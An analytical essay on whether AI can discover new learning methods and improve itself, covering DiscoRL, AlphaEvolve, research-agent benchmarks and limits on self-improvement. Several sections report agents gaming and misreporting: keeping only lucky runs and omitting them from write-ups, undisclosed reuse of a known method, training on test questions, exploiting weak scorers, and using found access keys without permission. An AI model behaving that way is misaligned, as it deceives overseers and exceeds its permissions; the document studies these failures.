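Most reinforcement learning agents learn by formulas that people wrote. For example, DQN, a well-known method from the 2010s, trains an agent to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. DiscoRL, a system from Google DeepMind (Oh et al., 2025), replaces such formulas with a neural network called the meta-network. The meta-network reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets, and the agent changes its parameters to move its outputs towards those targets. The agent also makes extra predictions that have no assigned meaning, so optimising the meta-network can determine how they are used.

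The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing useful from it. Many agents learn at once, each in its own game but all using the same meta-network. The outer search measures how well they do and differentiates through their updates to find which changes to the meta-network would have increased their reward.

The researchers discovered their first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that it scored 13.86 on those games, a higher score than any published rule designed by people had achieved. The score is an average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. The unassigned predictions carried information about large rewards about to arrive and about how undecided the agent's later choices would be.

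A rule could score well on its training games just by being suited to them, so the results on other games matter more. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest for the dungeon game NetHack. The researchers then added ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional games to the training tasks. The resulting rule, Disco103, did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark they reported, including games that neither search had used. An earlier rule, described in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020), was trained only on toy environments but still learned to play Atari games to some extent.

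The discovered rule is not the best choice everywhere. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared Disco103 with DQN on six tasks, training five new agents per method for 4 million steps each. He also discovered a rule of his own with DeepMind's procedure, using games whose physics and rewards came from random neural networks:

| Task | Untrained rule | Rule from random games | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
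| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN had the higher average on four of the six. The comparison puts Disco103 at a disadvantage, because DeepMind discovered it using large networks that learned from images over much longer runs, while Gaspard's agents were small networks that read short lists of numbers. Scores also varied widely between agents trained in the same way.

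Gaspard's own rule did worse than DQN on all six tasks, but it beat its untrained starting point on all of them after training on sixteen games that nobody had designed individually. The search took about 616 GPU-hours, whereas Disco103 took 2,048 of Google's TPU cores for 60 hours. On four random games kept out of the search, his rule scored 96% of the way from random play to DQN.

These searches worked within reinforcement learning, so DiscoRL is stronger evidence about learning rules than about paradigms. People decided that an agent would receive rewards, that a network would supply targets and that the agent would move towards those targets. A gradient search over the meta-network's weights can't find a method with a different structure.

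### Searching over programs

A program can express any learning method, but programs don't vary smoothly, so a search has to propose them and test them. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google started from empty programs. An evolutionary search added and altered basic mathematical operations at random and kept the programs whose learners predicted best. It arrived at two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation.

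*AutoML-Zero* rediscovered backpropagation by scoring only the accuracy of the finished learner, without scoring the steps towards the algorithm. The search could build on early programs that predicted slightly better than chance. The researchers made this much easier than the original discovery, since they knew which operations would be useful and divided every program into parts for setting up, predicting and learning.

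Most random edits produce programs that don't work. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, a 2025 comparison of search methods, recommends that many systems use a language model to propose changes instead. It also finds that searching for explicit formulas scales poorly when an algorithm has many inputs.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this for programs in general. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. A language model receives earlier programs with their scores and proposes edits. The system scores each new version and keeps a varied collection of good ones to build on. Alexander Novikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from a 1969 algorithm.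 AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose its edits, and it sped up a piece of the code used to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a small self-improvement loop, but the faster code does the same calculation as before, so Gemini's loss and update rule did not change.

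### An agent that rewrites its own code

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, applies a similar search to the research agent itself. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe two loops. In the inner loop, an agent gets a codebase and a fixed budget and edits the code to raise a score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code:

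1. The outer agent reads earlier versions of the inner agent, with their grades, and proposes a rewrite of the best one.
2. The new version works on a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent design. It sees one set of scores while it works.
3. The system grades its final solutions on private data that it never saw.
4. If the average private grade beats the best so far, the new version becomes the one to edit next.

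The language models inside the agents stayed the same, so only the surrounding code could improve. That code controls what the agents try next, what goes into each prompt and which solution they submit.

Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, one of them a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the selection tasks.

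The accepted changes resemble good engineering practice. The first agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all of its attempts descended from one draft. The final agent spreads its attempts over five strategies, using a method from 2002 for dividing effort between options, and every fifth step it tries its best solution under a different strategy. It also summarises its history instead of copying it all into each prompt, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. The agent also gained a rule to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed it, they found that the rule had never altered a choice.

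The researchers also tested for reward hacking on separate tasks, in which agents wrote faster versions of small pieces of code. They counted a hack when the speed-up disappeared once the code ran inside a real training program. The rate fell from 55% to 32% (from about 21 of 38 cases to 12), although the search did not reward a lower rate. Less reassuringly, the final agent included a patch for a faulty scoring script that marked every test as failed whenever one failed. The repair was sensible, but it meant the agent's code could affect the program that graded it.

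Srikanth and colleagues tested whether the improved agent was also better at making improvements. They used a version from halfway through the run to run the outer loop and compared it with the production agent in the same role. Over three runs each, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent seemed to reach this level in about half as many steps, but they consider three runs too few to confirm the difference.

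Changing an agent's code does not yet amount to changing how a model learns. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving systems, reports that most agents on the AI4AI-Bench benchmark do not change the core learning algorithm.

### Redesigning a network during training

*Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), from the company doubleAI, describes an agent that watches a network while it trains, looks for what the network is failing to learn, and can change the data, the loss, the update rule or the architecture. The agent often writes a short program and inserts it as a new layer. Gradient descent then sets how much the rest of the network relies on that layer, but it could not have added the layer, because it only makes small changes to existing parameters.

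The largest gain was on CLRS-Text, a collection of textbook algorithms written out as text. An ordinary network handled the input sizes it had trained on but not the sizes in between, like a person who can sort lists of four and eight items but not six. Training for twice as long did not help. Adding layers during training raised accuracy at the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent on itself, and its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%.

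The company itself reported these early results. The contests have only a few dozen problems in total, so seven points is a handful of extra correct answers. In the CLRS-Text experiment, the agent may have supplied knowledge that the network lacked. The standard algorithms appear many times in any coding model's training data, and writing one of them into a layer is different from discovering a better way to learn. However, the post reports that the same layers behave differently when they are added at the start of training instead of partway through, which is harder to explain by the agent's prior knowledge.

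### Can an agent rediscover a recent method?

Epoch AI ran a more direct test in October 2026, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique for a pretrained model. The goal was to match the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

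On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It made training much slower, and at equal running time it achieved 15%. Most of Sol's gain seems to have come from existing methods that it could look up. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its repeats out of its write-up.

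Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without disclosing this. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but stopped after several bad results. The researchers also gave Fable 5 the paper's text, but none of these attempts matched the original.

The result is not good evidence for step 4, because the agents had a clear numerical target from the beginning. They failed because they had no good new idea and struggled to make a known one work. A method can be hard to find even when it is easy to score. The test also covers only one invention, so we can infer little from it about how often agents would succeed across many.

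Agents have done better on some narrower research problems. Anthropic had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and what the strong model would reach with correct labels. If those were 60% and 80%, a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4%. Two researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. However, they were compared with people tuning existing methods, while Epoch AI's agents had to match a new one.

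According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 also set a record in a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one graphics processor, and it was the best at exploiting the wording of the task.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) separated the choice of experiments from the programming. The model being tested decided what to try, and the same coding agent carried out the experiments for every model. On eight fixed research problems, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. So a model can choose experiments well when it is given a problem and a way to score results, but inventing a paradigm may also involve choosing how to score them.

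### How would past paradigms have scored?

A search could find the next important way of learning by raising scores on existing tests if every earlier one had beaten its rivals on the tests of its day. Some did. In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. Their error rate was 15.3%, and the next best entry's was 26.2%. In 2018, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI pretrained a network to predict text and then trained it further on each language task. They set new records on 9 of 12 tasks, and most of the previous records were held by systems built for the task in question.

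Two later changes would have looked worse on the old tests. One came with GPT-3, which introduced the practice of showing a model a few examples in its prompt instead of training it on thousands. Brown and colleagues reported that this approach scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tasks, well behind the 89.0 of the best system trained in the usual way. GPT-3 broke some other records, including one for guessing the last word of a passage, so the old tests would have shown some of its progress. But its main advantage, which SuperGLUE did not measure, was that it could attempt a new task straight away.

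Reinforcement learning from human feedback made a bigger change to what researchers measured. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task nobody had a good reward formula for. On Atari games, where the true score was available, their method often had trouble matching agents trained on that score. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues applied the approach to GPT-3. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter model. But the training made models worse on several public benchmarks until the researchers mixed some ordinary pretraining back in.

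A search that kept only what raised SuperGLUE scores would have discarded prompting with examples, and one that kept only what raised Atari scores would probably have discarded human feedback. Both ideas could be scored once someone decided to count examples or ask people which answer they preferred. The difficulty was choosing what to measure. Shi and colleagues' agents avoided it because people had told them which leaderboard to use.

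Even the two winners depended on earlier work. Researchers had built ImageNet a few years earlier by collecting and labelling millions of photographs, when most of the field used far smaller collections. Networks of the winning type dated from the late 1980s, but for two decades other methods usually recognised objects in photographs better. An automated search in 1998 that tested a deep network on the computers and data of the time could easily have rejected it.

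Four famous successes are a biased sample. Most ideas that do badly on existing tests are bad ideas, so a search can't make progress by collecting them.

### When a fixed objective misleads the search

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that this problem affects ambitious goals in general. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they write that the stepping stones to a remarkable result rarely resemble it, so a search that rewards resemblance will reject them. Stanley once bred a picture of a car on Picbreeder from an image that looked like an alien's face, and the eyes became the wheels. Nobody trying to breed a car would have chosen the face. Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work for modest goals, where the next step is more or less clear.

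Their best-known experiment used simulated robots in a maze. One evolutionary search rewarded robots for finishing near the exit. In a hard maze, where dead ends ran close to the exit, it succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, because robots that entered the dead ends outscored those that had started on the longer route to the exit. Another search rewarded robots only for finishing somewhere that earlier robots had not, and it reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs.

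But the second search also had a score. For each robot, the program measured the average distance from its final position to the nearest final positions of other robots, and the search used this score to decide which of two candidates to keep. The experiment therefore shows only that one objective, closeness to the exit, worked badly. To support premise 3, it would have to show that the task had no usable objective.

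Engineers can select for both novelty and quality. One approach sorts candidates into many categories and keeps the best in each, so that an unusual candidate competes only with others like it. AlphaEvolve uses a version of this for its collection of programs, and POET gives priority to unfamiliar obstacle courses for a similar purpose. *InnoGym*, a benchmark of 18 tasks for AI agents, gives separate scores for how much a solution improves on the best known one and how far its method differs from earlier methods.

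Searching for novelty has its own weakness. When Lehman and Stanley removed the maze's outer wall, robots could keep reaching new positions by wandering away from the maze, and the search rarely solved it. The search had worked before because the walls left few new places to go, and the exit was one of them. The space of possible learning methods is more like the maze without its outer wall, because a search can keep finding new methods without reaching a useful one.

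A designer also has to decide what counts as different. In the maze, robots counted as different if they ended up in different places, which was an easy choice. Comparing code would not work for learning methods. The rules w − η·dL/dw and w + η·dL/dw differ by one character, but the first trains a network and the second makes it steadily worse. Two programs with no lines in common can also carry out the same rule. A search could compare what the resulting learners do, but a person or another system would first have to choose the tasks for the comparison. If those tasks had all come from SuperGLUE, a model that could learn from a few examples in its prompt might have looked no different from other mediocre models.

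## Is AI self-improvement confined to narrow optimisation?

The automated searches for new learning methods all optimised a score, usually one that people had chosen. Step 5 of the argument is the stronger claim that AI can improve itself only by optimising what people have already specified. A system could be limited in this way because it can alter only a few parts of itself, or because it can alter everything except the standard used to judge its changes. Engineers have been removing the first restriction for years, but most published systems still have the second.

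### What can a system change about itself?

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, sort self-improving systems by which of five things they can change:

| Kind of system | Parameters | Training data | Objective | Architecture | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Training on its own outputs | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
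| Setting its own tasks | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging its own work | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Changing its own algorithm or architecture | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recursive self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Absolute Zero, which writes its own exercises, belongs in the third row, and AlphaEvolve belongs in the fifth. Weston and Foerster of Meta describe the last row as a theoretical vision. By late 2026 that row was no longer entirely theoretical, since doubleAI's agent could change a network's data, loss, update rule and architecture while gradient descent adjusted the parameters.

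The "Objective" column covers both the surrogate that a system optimises and the final measure of its success. doubleAI's agent could change the loss that the network minimised, but the company judged the results by accuracy on tests it had chosen. AlphaEvolve likewise works towards an evaluation function that a user has written. Such a system can redesign its surrogate, as GPT-4 did when it wrote rewards for robots, but people still set the final measure of success. Step 5 is therefore true of the system, however much of itself it can rewrite.

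### How many systems have a fixed target?

Chen and colleagues call self-improvement bounded if it raises a system's score under a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended if the system also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement. Their July 2026 survey covers 1,250 papers, nearly all of which study bounded self-improvement, typically with an automatic score and people who audit the results. Very few describe a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" without human review. The survey can't count companies' unpublished work, which Chen and colleagues think includes the most advanced.

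In a second count, *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (September 2026), Tan, Sun and colleagues examined what 45 recent systems use to check their improvements. They found that 69% aim at a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite, an answer key or a numerical score. Most of the others play games in simulated worlds.

Tan and colleagues also counted 55 working improvement loops across 22 fields and ranked each field by how its practical work is checked:

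1. Running tests or matching an exact answer
2. Running a simulation
3. Reproducing a published result
4. Carrying out a procedure with a physical instrument
5. Asking experts to grade the work, with no correct answer to compare it with

All but two of the 55 loops were in fields at the first three levels. The exceptions were a loop in robotic manipulation and one that classifies criminal charges. Tan and colleagues added 33 of the loops in August 2026, and none of those was above the second level.

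Gaps in models' knowledge don't explain why some fields have few loops. Models score between about 68% and 81% on tests of knowledge in economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy, which is similar to their scores in fields with many loops. Across the 17 fields with knowledge scores, Tan and colleagues found that ease of checking still predicted the number of loops after they controlled for knowledge, while knowledge no longer clearly predicted it after they controlled for ease of checking.

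Researchers naturally start in fields where results are easy to check, so these counts of where they have built loops don't show that a loop in history or law would fail. Tan and colleagues want self-improvement to move into such fields, but they tested their system only on programming and science questions with fixed answers.

A machine-checkable target isn't always narrow, either. A proof checker can verify a proof of any theorem someone can state formally, which is how one kind of evaluator could be used for so many of the mathematical results of 2026. Most of these systems are better described as fixed than as narrow.

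### One metric or many?

Nathan Lambert thinks automated research is too narrow. He expects agents to do well at raising a single score, but he thinks the best researchers make many ideas work together while watching many measures at once. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he predicts that AI will become central to its own development but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

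*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a real stage of model development. In each run, an agent received one of four small language models that had only been pretrained, one of seven target tests, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor. It had to find or make training data, choose a method and submit a better model. The benchmark compared the results with the versions that the models' own developers had trained to follow instructions.

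| | Weighted average | Function calling | School maths | Competition maths | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Best agent in March 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 94.4 | 69.5 | 7.5 | 26.4 |
| TrainExplorer | 39.0 | 92.0 | 78.5 | 11.4 | 34.7 |
| Developers' own versions | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 29.2 | 70.2 |

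The last entry in the table, described in *TrainExplorer* (2026), is a team of agents that runs on the language model GLM-5.2. Between March and November, the best agents went from closing 36% of the gap between the starting models and the developers' versions to closing 72%. They beat the developers at function calling, in which a model must call software with exactly the right inputs.

The comparison favours the agents because each one trained a separate specialist for every test. An agent's average therefore combines 28 models, while the developers' average comes from four models that also had to be good at everything else. But the agents had only ten GPU-hours, while developers spend thousands on this stage. Lambert attributes more than 90% of the difficulty of this kind of training to gaining the last few points of performance, especially without harming the model elsewhere. PostTrainBench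 can't test this claim, because the agents trained specialists and never had to protect one ability while improving another.

Balancing many scores is still optimisation, as it was for the delivery service with an accident limit. Lambert is therefore arguing that the work will be hard for agents, not that nobody could write down what success means.

### Agents that don't change course

An agent can get stuck on one strategy even when it has a single score to optimise. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, examined 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. They counted a change as strategic if it altered the training algorithm, source of data or sequence of stages. All other changes, such as fixing bugs or adjusting the step size, counted as execution. Only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs (2.1%) involved a change of strategy.

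The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by training all of a model's parameters on worked examples, while Codex CLI usually trained only a small number of the parameters. Both then spent the rest of their time adjusting their initial strategy, even on competition maths, where it almost always failed.

Lim and colleagues gave one agent a journal, a library of training advice and a second agent that reviewed its models. Its scores rose a good deal. It adopted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On one test it wrote a reinforcement learning script, as the reviewer had advised, but never ran it.

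When a person told the agent to switch strategies partway through, it carried out the new strategy competently. On all three tests, it scored higher than when it continued alone from the same point with the same remaining budget, by up to 17.44 points. Lim and colleagues conclude that agents are able to use another strategy but don't decide to try one. They used Claude Opus 4.6 for this experiment because the newer models they tried gave less consistent results or trained on the test questions, so the finding may not hold for later models.

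This supports step 5 as a description of those agents, but it is no reason to think training couldn't fix the problem. The final test score shows whether a switch helped, so a trainer could reward good switches. *TrainExplorer* partly fixes the problem without training the agents. One agent first lists possible strategies from a library of more than 300 papers, and the others then change one component at a time so they can tell which change helped. The system changed strategy 37.5% of the time, against 9.5% for Claude Code, and its average score was 7.3 points higher than Claude Code's with the same language model. In tests on the smallest starting model, removing the planning step lowered the score by 5.3 points, and allowing several changes at once lowered it by 3.6.

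*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) takes the more direct approach of building many practice tasks in model training, so that a model can learn the skill itself from recorded attempts. Both systems widen the range of methods an agent will consider. But the strategies in *TrainExplorer*'s library came from human research, and a fixed test still determines which one is best.

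Agents have done worse on work without a ready-made test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate. It is also hard to attribute the failures to the lack of a score, because the agents in Epoch AI's test had a clear numerical target and still failed to match a recent human method.

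### A research agent that wrote its own test

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system, built by an independent researcher, that comes closer to setting its own objectives. Its agents work on a problem for up to an hour each, and a program scores their solutions. The system beat the best published results on four open problems in quantum information, and the model use cost under $200. It can also rewrite its own prompts, tools and working notes, but it can't change the part that holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data and the budget.

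The system's self-improvement has achieved little so far. After 16 runs it wrote four pieces of advice for itself, including not to repeat searches covered in earlier notes. With this advice, its score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on another. But the revised version cost 2.02 times as much as the original, and the rules allowed at most 1.5 times, so the system rejected it. The original version therefore produced all the discoveries. Ganesan had also helped by replacing the system's list of search strategies by hand, and one of the four quantum results came in the first mathematics session after that.

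The system can also work from only a general goal. One agent picks an open problem and writes a program to score solutions. A second tries to fool that program with invalid solutions, others search for an answer, and another checks the best answer without seeing the scoring program. In the first of three such runs, the second agent noticed that the chosen record was out of date. Without that check, the system would have claimed to beat a record of 215 by rediscovering a solution that others had already improved to 223.

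The second run was about sorting networks, which sort any list by making a fixed series of comparisons. For lists of 31 items the record was 180 comparisons, and fewer is better. The agent that wrote the score meant 175 comparisons to earn 1 and 186 to earn 0, but it entered the two ends the wrong way round. The system therefore calculated

score = (comparisons − 175)/11

This gave a score of 1 to a network with 186 comparisons, 0.455 to the record, and 0.364 to a network with 179, which would have been a discovery. The automatic checks all missed the error because they confirmed that the program counted comparisons correctly but didn't test whether a better network got a better score. No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, so the mistake did no harm this time. If one had, the final report would have left it out.

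People make this mistake too. Ganesan himself reversed a score on a chip-design task, but caught it before any agent started work. The Infinity Machine still shows that step 5 isn't literally true of every system, since its agents chose a problem and specified what would count as solving it. They did so within limits that a person had set. The goal asked for problems whose answers a program could check exactly, and in the last two runs Ganesan also named the table of records to work from. All three runs matched the record but did not beat it.

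### Training with no outside signal

Hector Zenil, a computer scientist, argues for a mathematical limit. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, considers a series of models in which each one learns from a mixture of outside information and the previous model's output:

training data = α·(outside source) + (1 − α)·(previous model's output)

Here α is the share of the mixture that comes from outside. Each new model learns to imitate the mixture as closely as it can. Zenil proves that if α shrinks towards zero, the models degenerate. They lose variety, and their output drifts at random.

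Suppose, for example, that a model writes "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, and its successor copies the proportions it finds in ten samples. The samples rarely split five to five, so the successor is usually a little biased, and the next model inherits that bias along with new sampling error. The chance that two outputs from the same model differ starts at 0.5 and falls by an average of 10% with each generation. After 20 generations it averages about 0.06, and eventually every model writes only one of the two words. If each sample instead has a one-in-ten chance of coming from a fair coin, the average stops falling at about 0.32.

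How much this limits self-improvement depends on what counts as outside information. Zenil's definition includes feedback from an environment, simulation results and any output that an external verifier has checked. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a model that learns from proofs that a checker has accepted, or from programs that have passed their tests, as long as such results remain a fixed share of its training.

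Zenil replies that people who predict runaway self-improvement imagine systems that need less and less outside input, so on their view α must approach zero. But a system can need less input from people without needing less from the world. An automated laboratory with no staff would still get the results of its experiments. The theorem therefore supports the worry, which Pickering also raised, that a model trained only on its own unchecked output will get worse, but it doesn't show that people have to specify each objective.

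### Who writes the harder test?

A system has nothing more to learn from a fixed test once it gets everything right. In an online debate in 2023, one participant expected a system trained on a large set of human-written tasks to level off somewhat above human ability, because people's understanding limits how hard a test they can write and grade. The other answered that engineers already deal with this problem by adding harder tasks, and that a system able to do an engineer's job could do the same, much as mathematicians set themselves harder problems. The first replied that such a system would design a new test only if somebody asked it to.

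Later systems mostly support the view that a machine can make a test harder. Absolute Zero's exercises get harder as the solver improves, and the Red Queen system replaces its graders during the search. The objection that people still initiate the work is stronger. People started each of these loops, and the Infinity Machine looked for open problems because it was instructed to.

A system can also make a test harder without noticing that it measures the wrong thing. For example, it could have written ever harder versions of SuperGLUE without measuring how many examples a model needs to learn a task, which is where GPT-3 stood out. The agents in A-Evolve-Training did notice that their own score was no longer informative, but people had told them which other score to trust.

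### Faster progress on well-specified tasks

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that self-improvement within these limits is already fast. METR (2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, which had access to internal data, thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

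The estimate is strong evidence that optimising specified targets can lead to more than trivial gains. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can choose the targets, because it covers well-specified tasks, and step 5 already includes the claim that AI can improve on those. People could also have chosen every research direction while AI did the programming and ran the experiments.

Anthropic has described the division of work in roughly those terms. According to Chen and colleagues, the company's essay on recursive self-improvement describes a scale from people writing all the code to agents designing and training their successors. In May 2026 its model Claude was reportedly writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted. The essay identifies the remaining bottleneck as setting the direction of research by deciding which problems matter. This is a company's account of its own work,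 and Chen and colleagues use it to frame their survey rather than as evidence.

### How much can a human bottleneck slow things down?

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and people spend 20 of them choosing directions and judging results. If AI does the other 80 days' work ten times faster, in 8 days, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster overall. Even if the automated part took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed fivefold.

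In general, if a share h of the time stays human and the rest runs s times faster, the overall speed-up is

1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

The 20% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the true share, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share that stays human | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
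| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0% | 10 | 100 | None |

If humans do 20% of the work, making the AI ten times faster again adds little. Reducing the human share to 5% helps much more, and removing it removes the limit. A doubling of speed like the one METR estimated would be possible even if humans still did 44% of the work and AI did the rest ten times faster. We therefore can't tell from a twofold speed-up whether machines have started to choose directions.

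This calculation assumes that the human part takes as long as before and that nobody can do it while the machines are working, and both assumptions could be wrong. When attempts take little effort, the human part gets shorter because a laboratory can try problems instead of debating which ones look solvable. But it also gets longer because people have more results to judge. Experiments also need computing time, and having an agent write the code quickly doesn't make a large training run any shorter.

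### What forecasters make of it

Forecasters disagree about what will happen to the human share. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress substantially. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If the group is right, people will no longer be needed to choose directions, and the limit in the last row of the table will apply. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. To replace researchers fully, AI would also have to learn the part of the work that such estimates measure least well.

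Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, which fits the counts by Tan and colleagues. They don't assume that automated research will lead to superintelligence, and they expect people and organisations to set the pace at which AI changes society, however fast the research goes. For example, a hospital still has to retrain its staff and change its procedures before it benefits from a better model.

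The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about what AI will be able to do and the other about its effects. Research could speed up sharply while most of the economy changed slowly. The forecasts do conflict on open-ended work. If the chasm lasts, the human share of research will stay well above zero, and progress will look more like Lambert's straight line.

### Control over the objective

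A system that optimises only what people specify, as in step 5, may not leave people in charge, because agents can break the rules they are given and people don't always specify what they mean. Rank and colleagues barred their agents from training on the test questions and from submitting a model other than the one provided. Some agents trained on the test questions anyway, and some downloaded a finished model instead of training their own. Agents also used access keys they had found to generate data without permission. The Infinity Machine's agents exploited weak scoring four times. In one case, an agent asked to build the smallest possible network that could add got the parameter count down to one by rewriting the other parameters as constants in the code. The scoring program didn't count those constants, although the network still depended on them.

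A practical defence is to keep the score out of the system's reach, as the Infinity Machine and A-Evolve-Training do. This protects against tampering, but the score can still be wrong. A person normally has to approve any scoring program that an agent writes for the Infinity Machine, but the reversed score got through in the mode that replaces this approval with automatic checks.

Weston and Foerster want people to stay involved by choice. They propose building AI that does research with people, including identifying problems and creating benchmarks, and they argue that this would be safer and faster than leaving the AI to work alone. The claim about speed is plausible while people are better at choosing directions, since a badly chosen direction wastes the work that follows. It becomes doubtful once AI chooses just as well, because the human part would then be the slowest step. A laboratory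 could still keep people in charge of objectives, but if it reserved 20% of the original work for them, it could never run more than five times faster, while a competitor that reserved none would not have this limit.
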